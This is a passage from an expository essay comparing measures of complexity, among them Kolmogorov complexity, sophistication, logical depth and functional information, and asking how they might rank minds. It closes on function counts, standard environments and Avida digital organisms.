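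Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on language. If a language had a single word for every possible property, every hypothesis would be one word long, and length would not indicate which hypotheses generalise. But brains and computers have limited vocabularies, so it is efficient for them to give the shortest forms to the rules that apply most widely. Bennett suggests that natural selection favours such vocabularies because it favours versatile organisms. Short hypotheses would then tend to generalise because general rules have acquired short forms. In a system that had not been selected for versatility, shortness and generality might be unrelated.

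## Which parts of a description should count

Anyone who estimates a mind's description length has to decide which details are noise, which reference machine to write the description for, and how finely to describe the system. Noise alone can take up most of the description. The *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* estimates that a molecule-by-molecule record of a brain would take 3.1 × 10¹⁴ terabytes, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷ bits. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water, so the same weight of water should need roughly as many bits. A tonne of water going over a waterfall would then need several hundred times as many bits as a brain, although nobody thinks the water is more complex than a mind.

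We can describe only the brain's connections and leave out its molecules. But then we should be allowed to simplify the waterfall too, as Bar-Yam did with helium, and someone has to decide which details to leave out.

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, concludes that Kolmogorov complexity measures randomness, not organisation. (This is not the Bennett who prefers the weakest hypothesis.) A working genome contains less information than a random string of the same length, because most random strings wouldn't produce a living thing. Part of what it does contain is "frozen accidents", details that evolution could just as well have settled differently. For example, proteins that apparently do the same job in different species can differ by several per cent. (Physical complexity, which counts only the information a genome holds about its environment, is one way of leaving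 such accidents out.)

### Four ways to leave out the noise

The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define the *effective complexity* of a thing as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. To find the regularities, one guesses what sort of process could have produced the thing and treats as random whatever that process left to chance.

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turn this into mathematics. A theory of a string x is a probability distribution E over strings. It has two costs: K(E), the number of bits it takes to state the theory, and the entropy H(E), the number of bits the theory leaves to chance. A good theory makes x a typical outcome, with a probability not much below 2^(−H(E)), and its two costs add up to no more than K(x) plus a small tolerance Δ. The effective complexity of x is the length of the simplest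 good theory:

EC(x) = min { K(E) : x is typical of E, and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

The theory "any string is possible" is short, but it leaves far too much to chance for most structured strings. Narrowing the theory until it predicts only x leaves nothing to chance, but makes it as long as the shortest program for x.

The computer scientist Moshe Koppel's *sophistication*, which goes back to an idea of Kolmogorov's, uses a set of strings S instead of a probability distribution. One first says which set x belongs to, in K(S) bits, and then which member of the set it is, in log₂|S| bits. For a page of Finnish, S might be the set of all grammatical pages of Finnish. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) gives the definition in this form:

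soph(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S, and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here c is again a small tolerance. Ay and colleagues prove that sets can serve nearly every purpose that distributions serve in their definition, so the two measures are closely related.

Charles Bennett's own proposal, *logical depth*, counts computing time. A deep object is one that shows signs of a long computation. Imagine a monkey typing random programs into a computer. Let P(x) be the chance that a program prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the chance that it does so within t steps. Then x is more than t steps deep, with b bits of confidence, if

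Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b)

If b is 10, programs that finish within t steps contribute less than a thousandth of the total probability of producing x. It is then about as unlikely that one of these programs produced x as that a fair coin lands tails ten times in a row.

Goertzel (1992), in *Measuring Static Complexity*, objects that depth can depend on a single bit. Suppose that one program for x is 1,000 bits long and runs for ten minutes, while another is 999 bits long and runs for ten years. If depth is the running time of the shortest program, x has a depth of ten years, even though the slightly longer program produces it in ten minutes. The objection holds for this definition but not for the one in a Complexity Explorer lecture, where depth is the shortest running time among all programs at most d bits longer than the shortest. If d is 1, the depth of x is ten minutes.

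Goertzel's alternative doesn't look for a single best description. A *pattern* in x is a program y, together with some data z, that produces x and costs less than x itself:

a|y| + b|z| + cC(y, z) < |x|

The bars stand for length, C(y, z) is the number of steps the program takes, and a, b and c are weights that the user chooses. *Structural complexity* is the total size of all the patterns in x. Each pattern on the list adds only the information that earlier ones don't contain, so nothing is counted twice. Goertzel thinks this is what people mean when they call a person more complex than a tree, and a tree more complex than a bacterium, since there are more insightful things to say about a person.

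### Three strings of a million bits

We can compare the measures on a string of a million zeros, a record of a million coin flips, and the first million binary digits of pi.

The zeros and the digits of pi both have short programs, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. Their effective complexity and sophistication are low too, since neither can exceed Kolmogorov complexity by more than the tolerance. The coin flips have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but "a million tosses of a fair coin" is a good theory of them. Ay and colleagues prove that the effective complexity of such a string is at most about the logarithm of its length, here 20 bits, plus smaller terms. *Meaningful Information* puts the sophistication of coin flips at about zero.

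The zeros and the coin flips are both shallow, since a fast program can print either one. The program for the coin flips contains the whole record. Bennett says only that pi's later digits might be deep, because nobody has proved that no short program finds them quickly. The ancient Greek method, which squeezes a circle between polygons with more and more sides, makes a short but very slow program. Modern formulas produce a million binary digits in under a second on an ordinary computer, but they may take more bits to write down, so the depth of pi depends on how many extra bits one allows.

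Structural complexity depends even more on the settings. The coin flips almost certainly have no significant patterns, so they score about zero. Writing a million digits takes at least a million steps, so if a step counts as much as a bit, even the million zeros contain no pattern. If steps don't count, the zeros contain far too many patterns. For example, a program could print a million zeros while also carrying 500,000 coin flips that it never uses. It would still be shorter than the string, so it would count as a pattern, and its unused bits would add to the total. Other programs could carry other unused bits, which would give the zeros an enormous score. Goertzel can't have intended this, but ruling it out requires a rule for deciding which bits are unused.

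| | Million zeros | Million coin flips | Million digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | low | about a million bits | low |
| Effective complexity | low | low | low |
| Sophistication | low | low | low |
| Logical depth | low | low | higher, perhaps much higher |
| Structural complexity | depends on the weights | about zero | depends on the weights |

Effective complexity and sophistication leave out the noise, but then all three strings score low, and it is hard to find anything that scores high. Ay and colleagues prove that strings of every length exist whose effective complexity is close to their length, but nobody can prove that any particular long string is one of them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Chaitin proved that any given system of mathematical proof has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't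 prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above that limit. A string with high sophistication also has high Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies, and no proof will ever show that a particular brain has a sophistication of a million bits.

Sophistication is also harder to estimate than Kolmogorov complexity. The length of any compressed version of x gives an upper bound on K. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* points out that approximating sophistication requires searching simultaneously over all possible sets and all ways of picking out x from each.

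### Who decides what is random?

A small change in the tolerance in these definitions can greatly change the result. Suppose that the shortest description of x consists of a 250-bit program and 100 bits of data, and that another description consists of a 50-bit program and 310 bits of data. The totals are 350 and 360 bits. With a tolerance of 9 bits, the sophistication of x is 250. With a tolerance of 10, it is 50. If the tolerance is large enough, every string has low sophistication. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that sophistication is in fact unstable in this way, and describes a variant that avoids the problem by adding the tolerance to the score as a penalty.

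The link between effective complexity and depth poses a more serious problem for measuring minds. Ay and colleagues prove that if a string's effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold, its depth must be astronomically large. According to Finzi and colleagues, the number of steps grows faster than any computable function of the sophistication. Bennett argues that a process a computer can simulate in t steps is very unlikely to produce anything much deeper than t. A brain comes from about four billion years of evolution, followed by growth and learning. Simulating all of that would take an immense number of steps, but far fewer than the theorem requires for high effective complexity. So a brain almost certainly has low effective complexity.

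"Start from something simple and run the laws of physics" is a short theory. The results of chance events along the way, including the person's genes and native language, go into the random part of the description.

Counting only regularities surely leaves out too much. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that the sounds of the words a person knows take 400,000 bits to store. Which sounds go with which meanings is largely an accident of history, so a theory of how brains develop could treat a person's vocabulary as random. But someone who lost those 400,000 bits couldn't talk to anyone. A measure that counts only regularities would treat this essential information the same way as the random motion of molecules.

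Gell-Mann and Lloyd let the scientist decide which properties matter, and they accept only theories that account for those properties. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who thinks it matters that the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics, is about 1/137. That scientist will reject theories that leave the number to chance, and will tend to assign the universe a higher effective complexity than a colleague who considers the number an accident. Adding such a requirement can raise the effective complexity but never lower it.

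In The Jim Rutt Show's *Seth Lloyd on Measuring Complexity*, Lloyd accepts that this makes the measure subjective until someone states a setting and a purpose. For a bacterium in a human gut, the setting is what it eats and what surrounds it, and the purpose is to reproduce. Its effective complexity is the length of a description of the machinery that lets it do so. The description includes the channels in its outer membrane but not the exact position of every molecule in them. This works well for a bacterium because reproduction is a fairly definite goal. For a human mind, one would have to list the functions it needs to perform.

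Logical depth needs no such list, and it counts computation that Kolmogorov complexity ignores. AlphaGo Zero's weights have a short description if the random numbers used in training do, but as far as anyone knows, getting from that description to the weights takes a huge amount of computing, which would make the trained program deep. Knowledge that a mind takes in ready-made adds almost no depth. A driver who memorises thousands of streets stores many more bits, but a program can copy out a street map quickly. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) makes the general objection that some highly organised objects are shallow because their organisation lies in how much information they contain, not in how long it took to compute.

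Things without minds can also be deep. Bennett judged that a beer can's pull-tab he found outside the conference hotel was probably nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer, because it is so implausible except as a by-product of one. When somebody asked about the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett replied that it was deeper than the beer can, "but maybe not much". This is reasonable for a measure of an object's history, but it does not work as a measure of minds, because a brain would score only slightly higher than a pull-tab.

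Finzi and colleagues replace the scientist's judgement with a limit on computing time. From all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a time T, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to specify the data using it. The length of that program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the remaining bits look random to anyone with only that much computing time. For example, the digits of pi count as random if T is too short to compute them, but as simple if T is long enough.

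Observers with limited time can also find structure that an observer with unlimited time would ignore. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, forming shapes that travel and collide in regular ways. Someone with unlimited time needs only the rules to predict what happens, but someone with less time predicts better by learning the kinds of shape and how each behaves, which takes a longer program. Similarly, biologists can't simulate a brain atom by atom, so they describe it in terms of neurons.

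The time limit doesn't determine whether vocabulary counts as structure or as random, though. In a description of a single Finnish speaker's brain, the sounds of the words could go into either part with about the same total length. The shortest description of a million such brains states the vocabulary once, in the program, so it counts as structure. A childhood memory that only one person has still counts as random, however many brains one adds. The result therefore depends on which brains one describes together, and it gives more weight to what people have in common than to what distinguishes them.

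### Is a human simpler than Microsoft Word?

The choice of reference machine caused an online argument over the claim that a human being is simpler than Microsoft Word. The claim was based on the human genome fitting into about 750 megabytes, which is less than a modern copy of Word takes up.

Critics replied that the two files are for different interpreters. Word's file runs on a particular kind of processor, while a genome needs the machinery of a cell. Someone with the DNA but no knowledge of cells couldn't build a human from it, and lizard DNA in a human egg presumably wouldn't produce a lizard. The interpreter can greatly change a program's length. Solving a system of linear equations is a small project in plain BASIC, but it takes one line in Octave, a language designed for mathematics. So a fair comparison has to translate both files into the same language.

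By the invariance theorem, such a translation adds at most a constant, and there is some reason to think the constant is small. One critic objected that the game Tetris, which fits into 6.5 kilobytes, can't run without hardware, so the hardware belongs in the description. But a very simple processor needs only one or two thousand logic gates, and its circuit diagram should fit into 10 kilobytes. That more than doubles the length of Tetris but adds very little to a file of several hundred megabytes. Bennett estimates that the program one simple universal computer needs to imitate another is typically a few thousand bits long.

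Nobody has written an interpreter for a genome, so we can only guess how long it would be. One participant thought that translating between the two machines would add at most 1 to 10 megabytes, because the laws of physics are compact and a simulation can be short however long it takes to run. Bar-Yam's guess for everything in the egg besides its DNA was smaller still. The genome also contains the instructions for much of its own interpreter, including the proteins that copy DNA and help to read it, whereas Word's file contains neither the processor's design nor the operating system. If the constant is 10 megabytes, the ranking stays the same as long as the two complexities differ by more than 20 megabytes. A machine with the genome built in would make the constant far larger, but it wouldn't be a fair reference machine.

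Logical depth depends more heavily on the machine. Bennett's example is a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. A billion steps on one machine could then be a billion billion on the other, so two objects have to differ enormously in depth before we can be sure that both machines rank them in the same order.

A better objection to the claim about Word is that Word's file is far longer than it needs to be. The relevant length is that of the shortest program that behaves exactly like Word, and software companies care much more about development costs than about file size. An early version of Word, which could do less, came on about ten floppy disks. These hold some 14 megabytes, or a fiftieth of the genome. Programmers who try to save space can make programs much smaller still. The shooting game *.kkrieger* has detailed textures, several weapons and a soundtrack,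 but it takes up less than 100 kilobytes because it generates most of its content from short rules. By one estimate, a version built with ordinary modern tools would take at least a gigabyte, or 10,000 times as much.

The genome isn't written in the shortest possible form either, and Kurzweil thought it would compress to 50 megabytes. So both file sizes are only upper bounds on complexity. To show that Word is more complex, one would ordinarily prove that no program shorter than the genome's upper bound can reproduce Word. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof, since the lower bound would have to be millions of bits. Word could still be more complex, but comparing the two file sizes doesn't support that claim.

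The comparison might show that evolution encodes the inborn design of a person in fewer bits than Microsoft uses for a word processor. Even if it is accurate, it reveals little about adult minds, because the genome is only their starting point.

### Synapses, molecules or behaviour

Even if everyone agrees on a reference machine, the figure for a brain depends enormously on the level of description. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, includes this level in his definition of a physical state's complexity, which is the length of the shortest message that specifies the state "up to the assumed resolution". Recording the position and momentum of each molecule in a litre of water to one more binary digit adds about 2 × 10²⁶ bits, over a billion times the *Roadmap*'s figure for all the connections in a brain.

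Quantum mechanics suggests one level of detail that isn't arbitrary, because it limits how finely one can distinguish the states of a gas. That limit is why Bar-Yam could give a definite figure for helium. But at that level, almost all of the description is about thermal motion. Warm matter has more possible states than cold matter, so a fever would make a mind more complex by this measure. Fluid on the brain would too, because it adds matter to describe.

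Bennett considered a measure that avoids the choice. Take two distant parts of an object, a and b, and calculate how many bits one saves by describing them together:

K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b)

Two cells from opposite ends of an animal contain the same genome, so describing them together takes at least roughly a hundred million fewer bits than describing them separately. This saving approaches a limit as the descriptions become more detailed, because the random motion of molecules in one cell carries no information about the motion in the other. A measure of complexity should exclude noise in this way. But smashing a piece of glass also produces a large saving, because the broken surfaces match atom by atom. So does copying random, meaningless DNA and stirring it into a soup. Bennett rejected the measure because such trivial processes can raise it so quickly.

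Zurek suggested another solution in the discussion after Bennett's talk. Observers are free to choose their own level of description, but those who can communicate easily will agree on which levels are simple to specify, and so will get nearly the same results. This excludes contrived levels, such as one that records every molecule in the left half of the brain and nothing in the right. But it doesn't settle whether to describe molecules or synapses, because both levels are easy to specify.

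The most promising rule is to keep only the detail that affects behaviour. Participants in the workshop behind the *Roadmap* discussed roughly this when they considered what a working copy of a brain would need. They thought the answer most likely lay between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also includes the cells' chemistry. Descriptions in this range would take between 8,000 and a million terabytes. The largest is about a hundred times the smallest, compared with 10¹⁹ times across all the levels in their table.

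But if a much smaller program with no synapses responded just as the brain does, the rule would count that program instead. The rule therefore ultimately measures the complexity of input-output behaviour, which depends on the inputs, so the problem of choosing a level of description becomes one of choosing an environment. Almost every synapse affects some response if a researcher can stimulate any neuron with an electrode and record from any other, but very few may matter individually if the only inputs are typed questions.

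This is why many people say that the purpose of a comparison determines the level of description. Gell-Mann said in the same discussion that anyone who measures systems by the length of their compressed descriptions should state the language and level from the start, because otherwise the figures have no definite meaning. The advice is sound in practice. Someone who wants to copy a particular person needs a description that includes the synapses, or something close to them. Someone studying how a bacterium fits into its surroundings can leave out its internal chemistry and describe only what it takes in and gives off.

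Changing the purpose of a description can reverse a ranking. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's and has about three times as many neurons, so a list of its molecules would be longer, and a list of its connections might well be too. A description of behaviour would presumably be longer for the human. Both rankings are valid, so calling one of these minds "more complex" is ambiguous without saying what is being described. Other rankings hold for any reasonable choice of what to describe. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a few thousand connections between them, ranks below a human in molecules, synapses and behaviour.

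Defenders of description length want to be able to measure the complexity of Bar-Yam's flashing object, or of a crow with an untested talent, without knowing what it is for. In close cases, they lose this advantage when they appeal to purpose. If the purpose is to compare what minds can do, one has to know which abilities matter before deciding which details to leave out. The resulting figure is still in bits, but it depends on a list of functions, with all the difficulties of drawing one up.

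## Which environment to count in, and how to count a general ability

A function count depends on a mind's surroundings as well as the mind itself. If someone who speaks only Finnish moves to a village in Japan, the move doesn't change their brain, so its description length stays the same. But they can no longer argue with a neighbour or read a road sign, so a count of the functions they perform would be much lower than at home.

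Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that people would quickly fail at almost everything they tried to do in the deep sea or interstellar space. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Inverse that an animal taken out of its environment is "basically hopeless" in the new one, though some animals have evolved a more general adaptability. Much smaller changes can matter too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which consistently go wrong when somebody alters a picture in ways that people can't see. If "recognises dogs" is one of the functions counted, such a program would get credit for ordinary photographs but not for the altered ones, although the two sets look the same to a person.

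Tools also change the count. Choi notes that a person who multiplies reliably with a pencil fails without one, even though they follow the same rules in both cases.

### What a standard environment fixes

Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at around 70°C on top of Everest, so chemists state the pressure when they give a boiling point. Function counts also depend on the environment, so a *standard environment* fixes the conditions and tasks for comparing different systems. The analogy is imperfect because pressure is a single number and chemists can convert a boiling point from one pressure to another, whereas nobody can convert a dolphin's function count in the sea into a count on land.

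The conditions include the tools available, the time allowed, the standard of success and how the subject gives its answers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, use the physicist Stephen Hawking to show why the last of these matters. Hawking could hear the questions well, but his slow and limited means of answering would have given him a poor score on a conventional intelligence test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want tests that work for people, animals and machines, which would have to separate what a subject can work out from how fast it can type or point.

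The choice of tasks is harder to get right. Intelligence tests contain a few kinds of puzzle, and scores on them indicate a wider range of abilities only if people who are good at the puzzles tend to be good at other things, which needn't be true of machines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a program that could take intelligence tests, though it left out some types of question, such as finding the odd one out. Its score was no evidence that it could learn to cook or run a shop, as a person's score might be.

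A list of tasks also contains only what its designer thought of. McShea counted a typical screwdriver as having one function. *A third transition in science?* asks how many uses a screwdriver has in London on a particular day, and starts a list. It can wedge a door shut, scrape putty off a window or, tied to a stick, spear fish. Its owner can also rent the spear to fishermen for 5 per cent of the catch. *The World Is Not a Theorem* adds that nobody can deduce an object's next use from the uses they already know. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't infer from this that its corners will crack coconuts.

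The list therefore sets an upper limit on the count. If it has 50 tasks, no mind can score more than 50, and two minds that perform all 50 will tie even if one can do many other tasks. Legg and Hutter avoid this limit by summing over every computable environment, but the weight they give each environment depends on the reference machine.

### Heat as the common environment

Su (2022), in *An Entropy-based Measure of Intelligence Degree of System Structures*, proposes an environment that needs no list of tasks. It is random thermal motion, the constant jostling of particles, which Su calls the most fundamental environment of life. A system scores well if it holds many different functions in reserve and also creates order in spite of the jostling:

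D(F) = h(F) × (1 − B(F)/B₀)

F is the rule by which the system changes from one moment to the next. The *functional entropy* h(F) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how varied the system's final states are across different initial states. The Boltzmann entropy B(F) measures how many microscopic arrangements the particles can take once the system has settled. B₀ is the Boltzmann entropy of the same particles when they don't interact.

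A gas has the greatest possible variety, so h is 1, but it creates no order, so B equals B₀ and D is 0. In Su's model of a solid, the particles are perfectly ordered, but the outcome is the same wherever they start, so h is 0 and D is again 0.

Systems in between can score higher. Suppose 100 particles sit on a line, and each keeps moving to the average position of certain others. If fixed links connect them all, they end up at one point. Only the position of that point depends on where they started, so h is at most 1/100. If each particle averages only with those currently near it, they may settle into five clusters, and h is then about 5/100. Su argues that both systems create the same amount of order, so the one with local interactions gets the higher score.

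But Su measures the variety without thermal motion and the order with it. The argument that both systems are equally orderly relies on an earlier result that random noise eventually brings the separate clusters together, so the functions held in reserve disappear in the environment that is supposed to be the standard. Su also proves that h is 0 for any system that settles into a finite number of end states, which means a digital memory with a trillion trillion possible end states would get the same score as a stone.

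Even with a repaired formula, heat would still be a poor test of a mind. Heat gives a system nothing to recognise or remember, so the system could resist it very well without being able to do anything people would call thinking.

### A computer without a program

Choi observes that a universal computer with no program has only one possible output, so its intelligence density is zero. Yet someone could load a chess program into it within seconds. Infants pose a similar problem, since a newborn performs few functions but may perform thousands by age thirty.

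Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) write in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become. In their sense, a *potential ability* depends on how quickly and how probably the subject would attain it. Hernández-Orallo (2017) goes further in *Cognitive Development and Potential* and calls every ability a potential. This view has some merit, because a person who speaks Finnish still has that ability while asleep.

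One could count the functions a system performs while observed, those it can perform on request, or those it could acquire in a set time. Choi's "addition man" shows how much the choice matters. He can only add single digits and carry, but he has a pencil and paper and understands multiplication as repeated addition.

Suppose the standard environment is a desk with six tasks, all in whole numbers: addition, subtraction, multiplication, exact division, powers, and square roots of perfect squares. The man spends the morning adding up bills, so he performs one function. If he were given all six tasks, he could also multiply, so he has two functions available.

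A teacher then spends an hour with him, and he learns to subtract by counting up from the smaller number to the larger. To divide, he keeps adding the divisor until he reaches the number being divided, and counts the additions. For powers he multiplies repeatedly, and for square roots he squares 1, 2, 3 and so on until a square matches the number. These methods use only steps he could already carry out, so by the end of the hour he can do all six tasks.

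We can compare him with a pocket calculator that has keys for the four basic operations, and with a computer that has no program.

| | Performed that morning | Available on request | Available after an hour of teaching or programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition man | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Calculator, used for the same bills | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Computer with no program | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The calculator and the man score equally on the first count, the calculator scores higher on the second, and the man scores higher on the third. The first count is the least informative because it depends on what happened to be needed that morning. A behavioural repertoire compiled by watching animals has the same weakness.

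The third count gives a system credit for what its teacher supplies. Landauer estimated that people retain about 2 bits a second, or 7,200 bits an hour. A computer with an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection can receive 50 million times as much. If the rules limit only the time, they favour the system with the faster connection, so they should also limit the amount of instruction. Without any limits, a universal computer with enough memory could acquire every computable function, so every general-purpose computer would have the same infinite count.

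The third count also has to allow for chance. If the man has an even chance of learning each of the four new tasks within the hour, his expected count is four, not six. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe stress that a potential ability depends on the environments the learner is likely to meet. With a bad teacher, the man could well learn none of the new tasks, and his count would stay at two.

The number of functions available on request is probably closest to what people mean when they ask what a mind can do. It describes the developed system as it is now. The number of functions a system could acquire is more relevant to a seed, such as a short learning program that can do almost nothing yet.

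### How rare an ability is

Any of these counts gives a difficult task the same weight as an easy one. In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak suggested measuring how rare an ability is instead. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, a work that Szostak co-wrote, define the *functional information* of a system as

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here x is a function, Eₓ is a level of performance at it, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations of the system that do at least that well. If one configuration in 1,024 reaches Eₓ, the functional information is 10 bits.

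Their first example is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, as would some misspelt versions. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would work, which is one in 140 billion, or about 37 bits (they print 36). The figure depends on the environment, since FIREONMAIN would presumably be of little use in a Finnish town with no Main Street.

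Random padding inflates a message's Kolmogorov complexity but not its functional information. Any message that begins FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST should bring the fire brigade, whatever follows. Adding a thousand random letters raises the message's Kolmogorov complexity by about 4,700 bits, but its functional information stays at or below 103 bits because at least one message in 26²² still works.

Researchers can measure functional information for simple systems. Szostak made many random strands of RNA, a chain molecule similar to DNA, and selected those that stuck to a chosen target. He then mutated the selected strands and repeated the process. In related work that Hazen and colleagues cite, binding ten times as strongly required about 10 more bits of functional information, so only about a thousandth as many sequences could do it.

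Hazen and colleagues also generated millions of random programs in Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves and evolve. About one program in 1,000 could carry out at least one logical or arithmetic operation, which makes this a 10-bit ability. In a sample of ten million, they couldn't expect to find any ability of more than about 23 bits.

Rarity did not increase smoothly with performance. Programs that carried out one particular operation at least 49 times were much rarer than those that managed 48. The paper suggests this is probably because some types of solution cannot exceed 48.

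Functional information always refers to one named function. An RNA molecule may have a lot of it for speeding up one chemical reaction and none for another. One can cover several tasks by defining the function as "performs at least five different tasks", but someone still has to list the tasks. Hazen and colleagues include the number of different tasks among their measures of performance in Avida.

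The measure could at least help with overlapping functions. Suppose one random circuit in 1,000 performs task A and one in 1,000 performs task B, so each task counts as 10 bits. If the two abilities are unrelated, one circuit in a million performs both, so together they count as 20 bits. If one in 8,000 performs both, they count as only 13 bits, because most of what A requires also serves B. McShea wanted to count a whale's feeding and swimming as more than one function but less than two, and this is one way to quantify that overlap.

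Nobody can calculate the fraction for a real mind, though, because that would require knowing what share of all possible brains could recognise a face. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) reports that Hazen accepts there is no way to quantify functional information even for a single living cell. He compares the problem to the motion of the asteroid belt, which is too complicated to calculate exactly but which engineers can approximate well enough to steer spacecraft through the belt. The comparison understates the difficulty for minds, because engineers can check their approximations against the positions of real asteroids, but nobody has a sample of random brains to check an estimate against.

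### Can a rock multiply?

All these measures assume that we can tell which functions a system performs. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. This seems to give a rock as many functions as a person. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument. A simple example of such a machine is one that alternates between two states, A and B.

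1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside influences such as light and gravity keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats.
2. Give the name "A" to all the physical states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" to all the others.
3. Under these names the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, exactly as the automaton would.

The same trick works for any automaton that takes no input. Chalmers objects that the names fit only what happened to the rock on that occasion. An object that really carries out a computation must also be disposed to do the right thing in circumstances that didn't arise.

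Choi instead replies that renaming a rock's states doesn't create independent outputs. The rock's state in one minute still largely determines its state in the next, and the rock still doesn't respond differently to different questions.

This deals with the rock, but a device adapted from Chalmers's paper is a harder test. The device writes down whatever numbers people type into it and does nothing else. Unrelated inputs leave unrelated records, so the records are independent by Choi's definition. If we rename each pair of numbers after its product, so that the record "756, 91" is called "68,796", the device multiplies numbers of any length, and its answers are as independent as those of the school method. Choi's condition can't exclude it, for the same reason that it couldn't exclude a program that copies its input.

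The problem seems to be that whoever assigns the names has to do the multiplication. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* suggests judging rival interpretations of an object by their Kolmogorov complexity. Reading a calculator's display takes only a short rule that matches lit segments to digits. A rule for reading the recording machine as a multiplier must contain a method of multiplication, which takes about 800 bits by Choi's figures. That method would produce the same answers from a bare list of the inputs, so the machine contributes nothing to the calculation.

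Anyone who counts functions can avoid most of the difficulty by deciding how to interpret the answers before the test begins. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues that there can be good, non-arbitrary reasons to label a system's states one way rather than another. Putnam accepted that one can't relabel inputs and outputs at will, and a rock given 756 × 91 never displays 68,796. His argument then applies only to what happens inside a system, which doesn't affect a function count.

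Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a limited period any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. That may be a problem for theories that treat a mind as a kind of computation. But matching a sequence of states doesn't give the rock an ability, because an ability has to cover questions nobody has asked yet.

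### Against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even if everyone agreed on the environment, the tasks and how to read the answers, any way of combining the results would be arbitrary. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The possible goals and environments vary enormously, and there is no natural way to divide them into types or to decide how much each type should matter. If one reasonable model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different figure.

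A plain function count has the same problem, because it gives every task equal weight. Suppose one system performs 9 of 10 verbal tasks and 3 of 10 spatial tasks, while another performs 3 verbal tasks and 8 spatial ones. The first scores higher, 12 to 11. If the examiner splits each spatial task in two, and each system can do both halves of every spatial task it could do before, the second scores higher, 19 to 15. McShea's rules for separating functions might settle how to divide some evolved traits, but not learned skills.

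The choice of weighting matters less if abilities go together. If systems that did well at verbal tasks nearly always did well at spatial ones, most reasonable weightings would rank systems similarly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that even human intelligence consists of fairly separate abilities. That view is disputed, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is stronger for comparisons between species, or between people and machines. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman performance at some tasks with mistakes that few humans would make, so its success at one task is a poor guide to its success at another.

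Some rankings hold for any choice of weights, as long as none is negative. After his lesson, the addition man can do everything he could do before and four other things, so his score can't be lower than it was. Few pairs of different minds can be ranked this way, because each can usually do something the other can't. For example, a bat can catch a moth in the dark by listening for echoes, and a person can read a timetable.

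## Whether longer descriptions go with more functions in living and digital organisms

Nobody has a complete list of what a bat or a person can do, so it is hard to test whether minds with longer descriptions perform more functions. Researchers have mostly tested this on much simpler systems, where they can write the list of tasks themselves and keep the environment constant. Several of these tests use Avida, the software in which Hazen and colleagues looked for rare abilities among random programs.

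### Programs that copy themselves

An Avida organism is a short computer program that copies itself. LaBar and Adami (2016) describe how it works in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*. Its genome is a loop of instructions, drawn from a set of 26, that runs on the organism's own simulated processor. Some instructions copy the genome into new memory, one instruction at a time, and then split off the copy. Copying errors can make offspring differ from their parents. The population has a limited number of places, and once they are full, each new program replaces the one in the place where it lands. Programs that copy themselves faster therefore leave more descendants.

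The environment also supplies random binary numbers, which a program can read, combine and output. Whenever a program outputs a number, Avida checks whether it is the correct result of one of nine logical operations on the program's inputs. If it is, the program's offspring get extra processor time. Avida rewards a correct result however the program produced it, but rewards each operation only once per generation.

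The number of functions is therefore exact. All the programs run on the same kind of processor, so a list of a program's instructions describes it completely, at about 4.7 bits per instruction. This length is an upper bound on the program's Kolmogorov complexity, up to an additive constant. The programs don't learn, so the seed and the developed system are the same.

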